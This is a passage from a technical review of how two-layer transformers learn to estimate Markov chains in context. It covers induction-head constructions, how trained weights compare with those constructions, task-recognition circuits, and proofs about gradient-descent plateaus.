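Two layers are still enough if the transformer has feedforward networks. For a hidden lag, copying heads in the first layer can store the candidate parents at every position. A feedforward network then looks up $\ln \pi(x_i\mid x_{i-\ell})$ for each lag, using S² hidden units per lag, provided that no transition has probability zero. One head in the second layer averages these log-probabilities over the prompt. The second feedforward network turns the averages into weights and applies them to the tokens already stored at position T. For a fixed prompt length, this approximates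 the Bayes-optimal prediction as closely as the width of the last network allows. Replacing the logarithms with the shares gives one step of mirror descent. None of the papers gives this construction, but it uses only standard parts. It avoids the third layer because a feedforward network, rather than attention, chooses the lag.

Two-layer constructions also exist for variable-order chains, but the known ones are very large. Zhou and colleagues mention one with about $S^k$ heads, which collects the statistics for every context and does the remaining computation in a very wide feedforward network, but they reject it as unrealistic for large vocabularies. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gives weights for collecting the statistics when k = 1, using one head in the first layer and S in the second.

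No published lower bound shows that any of these tasks needs more than two layers. Any such bound would have to exclude feedforward networks or limit the network's size. The evidence that more layers are needed comes from training experiments. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion trained two-layer attention-only networks on lags 1, 2 and 3 with four arrangements of heads. All of them failed, while training with three layers succeeded. The two-layer networks may have failed because the architecture can't solve the task or because gradient descent didn't find a solution.

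Feder and Urbanke (2026) found a similar pattern in a harder task in *Learning Source Structure*. Each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of symbols from two independent Markov chains, and the assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits per prediction compared with a predictor given the source. This was slightly worse than the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that did not model the pairs. Eight-layer models lost 0.040 bits, close to the optimal 0.038, but they had also trained on four times as many sequences, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

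## Do trained networks contain the constructed weights?

Researchers have compared trained networks with the constructions in four ways.

| Agreement in | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Compare the outputs on new prompts | Different circuits can produce the same probabilities |
| Attention patterns | Compare where each head attends | Which information produces the scores, and what the head copies |
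| Weight matrices | Compare the matrices after a change of coordinates | Whether small leftover entries affect the output |
| Causal role | Remove or replace one part and measure the effect on the output | How the weights carry out the step |

Identical weights would guarantee the other three kinds of agreement. In practice every match is approximate, so one kind of agreement does not guarantee the others.

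### Predictions alone

The early evidence on how one-head networks handle longer contexts came from their predictions. Rajaraman and colleagues measured how far the test loss of trained networks was above the optimum, averaging three runs for each chain order k. With one head per layer, two layers were enough for chains up to order 4, and three layers were enough up to order 8, the highest order they tried. Edelman and colleagues had earlier reported that their single-head networks could not beat an order-1 model. Rajaraman and colleagues note that training has to run long enough.

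The three-layer networks performed as the known three-layer construction would, but any other circuit that counts correctly would perform the same way, so their low loss does not show which circuit they learned.

### Attention maps

In 2024, Edelman and colleagues found that the attention patterns in both layers of their trained two-layer, attention-only network matched those of the first-order construction on first-order Markov chains.

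*What One Cannot, Two Can* extends the comparison to orders 1, 2 and 3, using networks based on GPT-2 with one head per layer and chains over a two-token vocabulary. It plots the second-layer attention on individual sequences beside the pattern an ideal order-k head would produce, and the two look much alike. For k = 3, the average first-layer attention weights increase from the most recent of the three preceding positions to the oldest, then drop to zero for earlier positions.

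The geometric code in the one-head construction also gives older tokens more weight, but the oldest token must have more than half of the total, because the feedforward network identifies it by its large share. Suppose the weights, from newest to oldest, were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. All eight contexts of a two-token vocabulary would still have different codes. But if the oldest token were A and the two newer ones were B, B would have the larger coordinate (0.55), and the network would mistake B for the oldest token.

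The paper's evidence on trained networks consists of attention maps, so it does not show whether the networks' feedforward layers extract the oldest token. Those layers could instead have learned a lookup table. With a vocabulary of two tokens and k = 3, there are only 16 combinations of the current token and the three before it. A vocabulary of ten tokens would give 10,000 combinations and make a table much harder to store.

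For k = 2 with five tokens, D'Angelo and colleagues compared their construction with a standard transformer that has two heads in the first layer. As in the construction, one of these heads copied from one place back and the other from two, and the matching head showed the same soft matching. The standard transformer's predictions were about as accurate as the construction's. But they did not compare its weights, and predictions and attention are not enough to determine what a score depends on, since the same high score could come from the token that the previous-token head copied or from a feedforward network's output.

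### Weights in token and position coordinates

A comparison of weight matrices has to allow for the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, do this by multiplying each matrix by the vectors it acts on. Write $t_a$ for the embedding of token a and $p_i$ for the embedding of position i. The part of the first-layer score that depends only on the two positions is

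$$p_i^\top (W_Q^{(1)})^\top W_K^{(1)}\, p_j$$

and the part of the second-layer score that compares the current token a with a copied token b is

$$t_a^\top (W_Q^{(2)})^\top W_K^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\, t_b$$

Rotating the residual stream changes the individual factors but leaves both products unchanged. In the first-order construction, the second expression is a positive multiple of the identity when written as a matrix indexed by a and b.

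Muşat and colleagues trained a standard two-layer attention-only network, with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, on lists of item-label pairs followed by a query item. The network had to supply the query item's label. In the new coordinates, the first-layer score matrix has four blocks, one for each pairing of tokens or positions with tokens or positions. The second-layer matrix has sixteen, because each vector now also contains a copied token and a copied position. The output matrix has eight.

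One block dominated each matrix:

- In the first layer, it was the position-to-position block, with large entries just below the diagonal, so every position attended to the one before it.
- In the second layer, it was the block that compares the current token with the copied one, with large entries on the diagonal.
- In the output matrix, it was the block that passes on the token retrieved by the second head, again with a strong diagonal.

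These matrices determine the network's output for every possible input. This is the closest match between an ordinary trained network and the first-order construction, although the task is copying, not counting. Muşat and colleagues attribute some of the noise in the other blocks to random initialisation and stochastic gradient descent. A little noise in the second layer's position blocks would hardly affect copying from a single match, but in a count over many matches it would weight some more heavily than others and could skew the estimate.

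They also trained a disentangled version, in which 19 numbers describe all the weights under certain assumptions about the data and the initial weights. At the end of training, three of these numbers were clearly larger than the rest, and these three correspond to the three blocks above. When they fixed the other 16 at zero and trained only these three, the loss fell in almost the same way but slightly sooner, so the induction head could form without the other parameters.

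For k = 2, D'Angelo and colleagues compared the weights of their trained disentangled transformer with the construction. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the second-layer score matrix has nine 5 × 5 blocks. In the trained matrix, as in the construction, only two blocks have large entries. One compares the newest token in the query's context with the token one place before the candidate, and the other compares the second-newest token with the token two places before the candidate. The first block had the larger entries under the hierarchical prior.

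The model trained without a BOS token, whose weights are shown, was initialized with exact copying heads in its first layer. Training could change these heads, but there was little reason for them to change. The second layer had no such initialization, so its structure is stronger evidence that training produces the constructed weights.

Symmetry explains part of the agreement. These tasks treat all tokens alike, and D'Angelo and colleagues prove that idealised training from a symmetric starting point preserves this property. A matrix that compares two tokens must then have the form

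$$W = aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. For one-hot tokens, the b term adds the same amount to every score and has no effect, so only a test for equality remains. The symmetry of the task therefore accounts for the diagonal within each block. It does not determine which blocks grow, and here the trained weights provide real support for the construction.

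In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found the same selection for k = 1. They trained a simplified attention-only network from zero on order-1 chains with ten tokens. The network could have learned content matching in the first layer, position preferences in the second, and four kinds of token comparison. Only two things grew: the first layer's preference for the previous position, and the block that compares the current token with the copied one. That block's diagonal entries grew equally, although the set-up didn't force them to.

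### A detour through the feedforward network

The networks with matching weights have no feedforward layers. Gibson and colleagues also studied a fuller transformer, with one head and one feedforward network in each of two layers, layer normalisation and a residual stream of width 64. They trained it on order-1 chains over ten tokens, with prompts of up to 256 tokens. When trained on enough different chains, it estimated transition probabilities from the prompt, and its attention followed the construction in both layers.

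To find which components supplied input to the matching head, they drew the network as a graph with 23 edges, each carrying one component's output to another. They replaced the vector on each edge in turn with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed.

| Input to the matching head | Source in the first-order construction | Main source in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
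| Query | Embedding of the current token | First feedforward network |
| Key | Output of the previous-token head | First feedforward network |
| Value | Embedding of the token at the matched position | First feedforward network |

The previous-token head is still essential, because a feedforward network works on one position at a time and can learn the preceding token only from that head. Write $f_i$ for the feedforward output at position i, which depends on both $x_i$ and $x_{i-1}$. The matching score is then mainly

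$$f_T^\top M f_j$$

where M has to read the current token from $f_T$ and the previous token from $f_j$. The value matrix reads a third item, the token $x_j$, from the same vector $f_j$. If the feedforward network simply passed both tokens on in separate coordinates, this would be the textbook computation with an extra step in the middle.

Gibson and colleagues call the two routes functionally degenerate, meaning that they do the same job. They suggest that the feedforward network may clean up or re-encode the pair of tokens, but they do not establish its purpose. The feedforward network is not strictly necessary, since an induction head also forms in their networks without it.

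When two routes carry the same information, removing one edge at a time can make both look unimportant, because cutting either one may change little. Gibson and colleagues therefore also cut all the edges outside the proposed circuit at once. The network kept much of its performance, so it did not depend on the textbook routes as a backup. They also revised the circuit because of this test, dropping one edge that had looked important and adding a direct route from the matching head to the output.

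As in the one-head design in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the query and key in the trained network pass through feedforward layers before the second head compares them. In that design, the values come directly from the token embedding, and the feedforward step is needed to derive one context code from another. That problem does not arise for k = 1, so the step serves a different purpose in the trained network.

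### Recognising a memorised chain

Most of the Markov-chain experiments described so far drew a new transition table for every training sequence. If training reuses a fixed set of tables, a network has an alternative to counting. It can store the tables in its weights, work out from the prompt which chain it is seeing, and look up the probabilities. With $\pi_c$ for the table of stored chain c, the ideal version of this strategy is

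$$\hat p(s) = \sum_c w_c\,\pi_c(s\mid x_T), \qquad w_c \propto \prod_i \pi_c(x_i\mid x_{i-1})$$

Recognizing a stored chain takes much less text than estimating its transition probabilities by counting. Identifying one of 128 chains takes seven bits, while a transition table for ten tokens has 90 free probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 stored chains, ideal recognition comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while counting needs around 10,000 to perform comparably.

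In networks that had learned this strategy, the first head still attended to the previous token. The first feedforward network turned each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector λ. The second head then averaged these vectors over the whole prompt instead of looking for matches, and the second feedforward network combined the average with the current token:

$$\varphi_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lambda(x_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad \hat p = \psi(x_T, \varphi_T)$$

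Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head, and the average $\varphi_T$ a task vector. The function λ has to be non-linear. In both of the prompts A B A B A B A B and A A B B A A B B, the tokens at positions 2 to 8 are three A's and four B's, and the tokens that precede them, at positions 1 to 7, are four A's and three B's. If λ were the sum of one vector for each token in the pair, the two averages would be identical, although B always follows A in the first prompt and only half the time in the second.

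Both circuits have a previous-token head in the first layer, so finding one is not evidence of an induction head. They differ in the second layer, where attention concentrates on matches in the induction circuit and spreads over the prompt in the other.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of the task vector by intervening on the network. They ran it on a sequence from one chain and replaced the second head's output with its output on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the second chain's table. In an induction head, the same swap would transfer a finished estimate for the other sequence's last token. In this network, it transferred the identity of the chain, while the current token reached the second feedforward network by a separate route. The task vectors mainly encoded which stored chain was likely rather than how often each pair had occurred.

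The account is less complete for networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. Swapping the task vector still had the same effect, but preserving the network's performance required keeping many more edges.

### How many chains it takes

With ten tokens, Gibson and colleagues put the threshold for forming an induction head at about 94 training chains, and the change there was abrupt. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps.

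The threshold of 94 depends on which circuit develops first in training, not on how much the network can store. Slowing the growth of the previous-token head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feedforward network the identity of the chain, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold.

Above the threshold, the induction head may not last. Networks trained on a few hundred chains first estimated from the prompt and later switched to recognition. The switch was inferred from the training loss, which fell below the lowest value an estimator can reach without stored knowledge of the chains. The switch came later as the number of chains grew, and an extrapolation suggests that it would never happen with more than about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of memorised chains, gives about 5,000. So for a few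 hundred chains, whether a network contains the constructed circuit depends on when training stops.

The upper limit seems to depend on how many tables the second feedforward network can retrieve. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one of that network's two hidden layers cut the limit by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the network that encodes the pairs barely changed the limit.

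Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found a similar division with 30 tokens and sparser transition tables. They varied the width of two-layer, one-head networks from 8 to 512 and the number of training chains from 1 to 10,000. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, especially if the networks were wide. Only wide networks trained on many chains learned to estimate transition probabilities, and the induction pattern appeared only in these networks.

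When there were many chains, networks with a width of up to 32 were too narrow to learn either strategy. A width of 32 is just above the theoretical minimum, since exact counting through a linear readout needs at least 29 coordinates for 30 tokens. The first-order construction uses 90.

The memorising networks of Lepage and colleagues attended uniformly to the whole prompt and showed no sign of a previous-token head. They may identify a chain by how often each token occurs, a simpler form of recognition that Gibson and colleagues also observed. Using pairs of tokens would be faster, but it requires a previous-token head.

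Whether a network learns to estimate transition probabilities from context depends on whether a stored table would remain useful, not just on the number of distinct chains in training. Lepage and colleagues trained networks on a single chain but randomly renamed its states for every sequence. These networks learned to estimate the probabilities about as well as networks trained on a new chain for every sequence.

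In another experiment, they gave the tokens new random vectors in every sequence, and induction heads no longer formed. They attribute this to the random vectors spreading each token's identity over all the coordinates, so that adding the previous token to the current one destroys information. The constructions avoid this by reserving a separate block for the copied token. Lepage and colleagues appended zeros to every token vector, which gives the first layer a similar free space. The resulting networks followed the count estimator even on chains with more than twice as many states as in training. These networks were also deeper and trained for longer, so the free space may not fully explain the result.

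### Counting without an induction head

The recognition circuit can also estimate chains absent from its training data. If λ gives every pair of tokens its own coordinate, the average records how often each pair occurred. The second feedforward network then only has to select the pairs that begin with the current token and rescale their frequencies. For the prompt A B A C A B C A, the seven pairs include "A B" twice and "A C" once. Since the last token is A, the network gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3, which is exactly the order-1 count estimate.

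Gibson and colleagues found that training can reach this solution. Their stripped-down model has no attention and averages the pair vectors, so it cannot form an induction head. When trained on enough chains, it came close to the best estimator on new ones, provided that the task vector had about S² coordinates, or 100 for ten tokens. With few training chains, it memorised them even when the task vector was this large. They got similar results from a full transformer when they forced its second head to attend uniformly.

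Good predictions on new chains therefore do not prove that a network contains an induction head. This alternative is unlikely for large vocabularies, at least in its exact form, because its width grows with the number of possible token pairs, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 tokens. The width of the first-order construction grows only in proportion to the vocabulary size S.

### Redundant heads and models trained on text

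The first-order construction has one previous-token head and one matching head. Trained networks with more heads often use several of each. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only network on a small labelling task that one induction head could solve. Several induction heads formed anyway, and their contributions added up. The connections between the layers were many-to-many, with one matching head drawing on several previous-token heads and one previous-token head feeding several matching heads.

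Redundancy complicates both weight comparisons and ablations. If several previous-token heads feed one matching head, the matrix to compare with the construction is a sum over all of them:

$$(W_Q^{(2)})^\top W_K^{(2)} \sum_h W_O^{(1,h)} W_V^{(1,h)}$$

Here h indexes the first-layer heads, and each head's term should be weighted in proportion to how much that head attends to the previous position. No single term has to resemble the constructed matrix. Removing one matching head may have little effect because the others can compensate.

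For language models trained on text, the evidence about weights is indirect. The test for positive eigenvalues that Elhage and colleagues applied to small attention-only models does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but it is weaker than finding a dominant diagonal. The matrix

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has only positive eigenvalues, yet if its rows stand for the current token and its columns for the copied one, a head with these scores would respond to A by attending to the tokens that followed B. Positive eigenvalues show a general tendency to match, not a correct match for every token.

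The causal evidence is strongest for small models, where Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads. Oskin found that many heads in Mistral-7B respond to longer matches, but this shows only that their attention patterns partly agree with the construction. D'Angelo and colleagues leave large models and natural text to future work.

Large language models may also use something like task recognition. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier work on task vectors and function vectors, which are internal states that represent the task a prompt demonstrates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved as induction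 heads earlier in training.

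## What is proved about gradient descent reaching the construction

When every training sequence comes from a new Markov chain, the loss falls in steps. Edelman and colleagues compared a two-layer attention-only network with several simple predictors during training. The network first gave every token the same probability. It then predicted from the token frequencies in the prompt, ignoring the current token, and improved little for a long time. The loss then dropped suddenly as the network switched to order-1 counts. A one-layer network never made this second drop. On order-2 chains, a network with three heads per layer also plateaued at order-1 prediction.

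The plateau at token frequencies seems to slow learning rather than help it. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains whose token frequencies carry no information. These networks learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Every proof so far simplifies the network, the data or the training procedure. The proofs also differ in how much of the solution is in place before training starts.

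### Two gradient steps in a minimal model

Edelman and colleagues analyze a model with no softmax and only two sets of trainable weights. A number $v_\ell$ for each distance ℓ replaces the first layer, and an S × S matrix W replaces the second layer's comparison of tokens. At position p, the model's output for token s is

$$f_p(s) = \sum_{i \le p} \mathbb{1}\{x_i = s\} \sum_{\ell=0}^{i-1} v_\ell\, W_{x_p,\,x_{i-\ell}}$$

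If only $v_1$ is nonzero and W is the identity, this counts the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. If only $v_0$ is nonzero and every entry of W is 1, it counts all tokens, which gives the predictor on the plateau.

Their Lemma 3.1 covers two-state chains, a margin loss (which penalises wrong tokens that score too close to the right one) and weights that all start equal. After one gradient step on both sets of weights, the diagonal entries of W have grown about four times as much as the others, so W already favours matches.

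The distance weights learn much less from the first step. Copying almost any earlier token helps a little, since tokens that were common before tend to be common again. The gradient for $v_\ell$ therefore depends mostly on the number of pairs of positions for which a token ℓ places back exists. This number is (T − ℓ)(T − ℓ + 1)/2, so for T = 100 there are 5,050 pairs for the current token and 4,950 for the previous one. The current token's weight increases the most simply because that token is always available.

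If W is still nearly uniform at this point, the model is close to the token-frequency predictor. Edelman and colleagues believe that a similar mechanism causes the plateau in transformers. The minimal model supports this only in part, because it spent little or no time on the plateau in their experiments.

In the second step, $v_1$ becomes the largest distance weight. The other odd distances also grow, although they are useless in the final solution. A symmetric chain shows why. Suppose a two-state chain repeats its current state with probability a, and let λ = 2a − 1. If the token ℓ places before a distant position i equals the current token, then $x_i$ is the correct prediction with probability

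$$\frac{1 + \lambda^{\ell+1}}{2}$$

When a is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this averages 2/3 for ℓ = 1, 1/2 for ℓ = 2 and 3/5 for ℓ = 3. Even distances give no advantage on average, because chains that tend to alternate cancel those that tend to repeat. Edelman and colleagues saw the same odd-even pattern in the first layer of real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

Two gradient steps also provably reach the order-1 solution in this model, with suitable learning rates and weight decay on W. But the second step has to use a different set of chains, chosen because they are the most informative about the correct distance. The result therefore applies to training with this curriculum, not to ordinary training.

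### Why simpler estimators hold training back

Varre and colleagues study the loss surface instead of the path that training takes. Their network has one copying head per lag. Its first-layer attention depends only on position, and its second-layer value matrix is fixed. They examine the gradient when the weights implement an order-j count estimator, with j smaller than the true order k.

Write q for the network's predicted distribution and π for the true one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

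$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E} \sum_s \big(q(s) - \pi(s)\big)\, \nabla \log q(s)$$

Suppose the token after A is B with probability 0.9 if the token before A was also A, and 0.5 if it was B, and that both cases are equally common. A perfect order-1 predictor gives B a probability of 0.7, which is 0.2 too low in the first case and 0.2 too high in the second. These errors cancel in the gradient unless the last factor, $\nabla \log q(s)$, differs between the two cases.

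At the weights that Varre and colleagues construct, the heads for the older tokens write nothing, and the second layer does not use the coordinates they would write to. Slightly changing only those heads' weights, or only the second layer's weights on those coordinates, does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero for both.

This argument is exact only for perfect order-j predictions. Theorem 4.1 bounds the gradient for a finite prompt and a finite scale c on the attention scores:

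$$\|\nabla L\| = \sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\, O\big(\|\pi_j - \hat p_j\|^2\big) + O\big(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\big)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the true distribution given the last j tokens, and $\hat p_j$ is its count-based estimate. The first term measures the sampling error in the counts. The second term comes from attention on positions that don't match, and it is small because the derivative of a softmax weight is proportional to the weight, so positions with almost no attention contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

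Varre and colleagues write that the first term decays exponentially in T. That rate looks too fast, because the mean squared error of a proportion estimated from n observations falls only as 1/n. Their conclusion still holds with the slower rate. At c = 2 ln T, for example, both terms are of order $\sqrt{\ln T}/T$ and approach zero as the prompt gets longer.

A vanishing gradient makes slow progress plausible near these points, but the theorem does not show that training reaches them or how long it stays nearby. In an experiment with k = 2, five tokens and two first-layer heads, training plateaued at the predicted loss. At the order-1 plateau both heads copied the previous token, so neither was switched off. One later switched to copying the token two places back. The theory extends to such duplicate heads, as long as no head supplies the token two places back.

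### Proofs that train one layer at a time

Nichani and colleagues prove that training converges to nearly optimal loss for any vocabulary size. They use a disentangled transformer and fix all but two blocks of its weights at the values in the construction. The trained blocks are a T × T matrix $A^{(1)}$, which holds the first layer's position scores, and an S × S matrix $A^{(2)}$, which the second layer uses to compare tokens.

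The data are the sequences on a fixed graph described earlier, with at most one parent per position, so order-1 Markov chains are a special case. The prior over transition tables has to satisfy four conditions:

- Every transition has probability at least γ/S, for some constant γ > 0.
- The next token's distribution depends noticeably on the current token.
- Renaming the tokens leaves the prior unchanged.
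- Every transition probability averages 1/S over the prior.

Tables with uniformly random rows don't always meet the first condition, because a transition can be arbitrarily rare. Nichani and colleagues note that such tables satisfy the conditions with probability 0.99 for a suitable constant γ.

Training has two stages, both with gradient descent on the exact expected loss. $A^{(1)}$ starts at zero and $A^{(2)}$ at $\beta_0 I$, a small multiple of the identity. The first stage changes only $A^{(1)}$, and the second changes only $A^{(2)}$. For a Markov chain with a sufficiently long prompt, Theorem 1 guarantees learning rates and training times for which

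$$L - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and c is an unspecified positive constant. Each position with a parent also ends up giving it at least 1 − O(1/T) of its attention. A second theorem shows that the trained network predicts well on any chain that satisfies the first condition, even one that the prior would rarely produce.

In the first stage, the gradient favours the pairs of positions that carry the most information about each other. Before the softmax derivative, the signal for attending from position i to position j is proportional to $\beta_0 g_{ij}$, with

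$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(x_j = s,\, x_i = s')\Big] - 1$$

where μ(s') is the long-run frequency of token s'. When j is the parent of i, this equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from being independent. Information can only shrink as it passes along a chain, so earlier ancestors give a weaker signal than the parent.

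In the symmetric two-state chain, $g_{ij}$ for a position ℓ places back is the average of $\lambda^{\ell+1}$. This is 1/3 for the previous token, 0 for the token two places back and 1/5 for the token three places back, the same odd-even pattern as in the minimal model. For the current position it is the average of λ, which is zero because the prior favours neither repetition nor alternation. The fourth condition guarantees this. If every chain had λ = 0.6, the current position would score 0.6 and the previous one 0.36, so the head would learn to attend to the current position.

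In the second stage, by symmetry, the changes to $A^{(2)}$ raise its diagonal entries relative to the others. The attention scale grows to order log T, as near-exact counting requires when matches score higher than other positions by a fixed margin.

Theorem 4 of *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves the same bound, with T + 1 in place of T, for a reduced version of that paper's one-head network. It holds only for order-1 chains and assumes the following:

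- The transition tables satisfy conditions like those of Nichani and colleagues.
- The first layer's position vectors reduce to one number per distance.
- The other first-layer weights are fixed so that attention depends only on these numbers and the head copies tokens unchanged.
- The feedforward layer is already optimal, so it produces the correct query code even when the first head's output is wrong.
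- The second layer's query and key matrices are fixed except for one number, the attention scale.
- The second layer's value matrix is fixed so that the output is the weighted average of the tokens it attends to.

Training first adjusts the number for each distance, with layer normalisation removed, and then adjusts the attention scale, with normalisation restored. Learning one number per distance is easier than learning a T × T matrix because all positions share the same preference from the start.

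At order 1, assuming that the feedforward layer is optimal skips little of what the network must learn, because the query code is just the current token, which a skip connection supplies. For longer contexts, the layer has to derive the query code itself, so the assumption would skip much of the learning.

### Training all the weights from zero

Muşat and colleagues don't split training into separate stages. Their first theorem covers all the weights of a two-layer disentangled transformer on lists of N item-label pairs followed by a query item. Items, labels and positions are random vectors whose distribution doesn't change under rotation. Training starts with every weight at zero and uses the exact expected gradient of a squared-error loss.

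Under these conditions the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, however long the vectors are. The proof uses the symmetry of the data. Applying any rotation or reflection F to all the items and labels leaves their distribution unchanged, so each token-comparison block G of the expected gradient must satisfy $FGF^\top = G$ for every such F. Reversing the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries of G are zero, and swapping two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal, so G is a multiple of the identity. A similar argument shows that the position blocks can include one further matrix, which links each label to its item.

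This restricts where training can go but doesn't show that it reaches an induction head. The second theorem addresses whether it does, but only for three of the 19 numbers: the strengths of the previous-token attention, the matching and the output. It fixes the other 16 at zero and assumes that all the input vectors are perpendicular with length one and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. Training is continuous, as if each gradient step were infinitely small.

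The three numbers then always pass 1/2 in the same order. The output strength passes it first, after a time proportional to N. Matching is second and previous-token attention is third, both after times proportional to N². The total time is therefore Θ(N²).

At first, attention is uniform and returns the average of everything in the list. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of that average, so the gradient for the output weights is of order 1/N. The untrained first layer also stores an average, so the last label's position stores its own item with a share of 1/(2N). The second head gives that position a similar share of its attention. The gradient for the matching weights is the product of these two shares, so it is of order 1/N². Once the model has learned matching and output, the previous-token attention has a strong gradient and trains quickly.

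Muşat and colleagues define the induction head as having emerged when all three numbers exceed 1/2, which is a weak criterion for long lists. With N = 100 and a previous-token strength of 1/2, the last label gives its own item 0.8 percent of its attention, compared with 0.5 percent under uniform attention. The theorem therefore gives the time at which the final rise starts but, unlike the result of Nichani and colleagues, does not bound the loss.

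### How long the plateau lasts

Gibson and colleagues calculate the waiting time for order-1 chains. Their simplified attention-only network has eight trainable parameters besides those that set how strongly it attends to each distance. Its output is a weighted mixture of four routes through the network: the current token, the first head's average, the second head's average, and the average passed through both heads. With uniform attention, the last three all return token frequencies. Training quickly removes the first route and leaves the other three with equal weights, which puts the network on the plateau.

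Let δ be the first layer's preference for the previous position and β the strength of matching in the second layer. Both are zero on the plateau. In a simple calculation that replaces sums over the prompt with their expected values, the first term that affects the loss is the product βδ. The plateau would then be a saddle point, and training could leave it with both numbers positive or both negative, but only the positive direction leads to an induction head.

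A more careful calculation finds two small terms that tip the balance:

$$L \approx L_{\text{plateau}} - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta, \qquad c_\beta \approx \frac{I\,H_T}{3T}, \qquad c_\delta \approx \frac{F_1}{3T}$$

Here $H_T = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$, which is roughly ln T, and I and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains.

The term in δ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier, so copying the previous token straight to the output helps a little. For ten tokens and uniformly random rows, $F_1$ is about 0.08. The signal comes mainly from the route that carries the first head's average to the output, a route the finished induction head does not use.

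The term in β comes from the untrained first layer, which stores at each position i an average of i tokens, including the token just before position i. If B often follows A, the averages at positions that hold B contain slightly more A than usual. A head that attends to positions with A in their averages will therefore attend to B slightly more than it would by chance. The constant I measures how much the rows of the transition table differ from the long-run token frequencies.

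The larger signal, the one for β, determines the waiting time. If training uses only the prediction after the full prompt, this time grows as T/log T. If training uses the prediction at every position, the time grows as 2T/(log T)² because shorter prefixes contribute stronger signals. For T = 1,024, the two expressions are 148 and 43, in arbitrary units.

To test the explanation, Gibson and colleagues randomly replaced the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the direct signal for δ but keeps the one for β. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time t, while δ grew as t² because it now depended on β. The T/log T scaling also held in a transformer with ordinary weight matrices but no first feedforward layer. More sophisticated optimisers and other position encodings produced effects that the theory doesn't include. The result is a leading-order calculation supported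 by simulations, and it has not been proved as a theorem with error bounds.

The time of T/log T is much shorter than the N² of Muşat and colleagues, although both analyses train on the last prediction only. The tasks differ in how many positions help the matching head. In both, an untrained second head gives each position about 1/T of its attention, and position i stores its predecessor with a share of about 1/i. Ignoring constants, the signal for matching is

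$$\sum_{\text{useful } i} \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{i}$$

In a long Markov chain, the useful positions are a fixed fraction of the prompt and occur throughout it, so the sum is of order (ln T)/T. In the item-label task, only one position holds the right answer, and in the theorem it is at the end of the list, so the sum is a single term of order 1/T². For T = 1,000, the two sums are about 0.007 and 0.000001. If the query could repeat any item in the list, a rough estimate of the sum would again include a logarithmic factor, giving a time of N²/log N, so having a single match accounts for most of the difference.

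### Which layer learns first

The staged proofs train the first layer before the second. When both layers train together, the second layer's matching gets its first useful signal earlier.

| Analysis | Second layer's matching at the start | Training | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | All token pairs score equally | Joint | Matching, then previous token |
| Muşat and colleagues | Zero | Joint | Output, matching, previous token |
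| Gibson and colleagues | Zero | Joint | Both grow, matching faster |
| Nichani and colleagues | Small multiple of the identity | Staged | Previous token, then matching |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Exact match test with an adjustable scale | Staged | Previous token, then scale |

The results are consistent because their starting points differ. Matching can begin without a previous-token head, since even a uniform average contains some information about the previous token. But if the second layer attends uniformly, its attention doesn't depend on what the first layer stored, so better copying can't improve it. This dependence appears in the gradient of Nichani and colleagues, where the main signal for the first layer has a factor of $\beta_0$ and would vanish if $\beta_0 = 0$.

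Starting $A^{(2)}$ at a multiple of the identity therefore builds in the preference for matches that must be learned in joint training. The staged theorems show that gradient descent can complete the circuit once this preference exists, but they do not cover how a network that starts without it leaves the plateau.

Edelman and colleagues found that the second layer learns before the first, but this order was clearer in their minimal model than in full transformers. In the *Birth of a Transformer* proof, the model learns the output matrix first and then the key matrices of the two attention layers. Similarly, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves that attention in a shallow transformer trained on a recognition task can learn in a single gradient step, but only after a step that updates the output layer.

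### Competition between circuits

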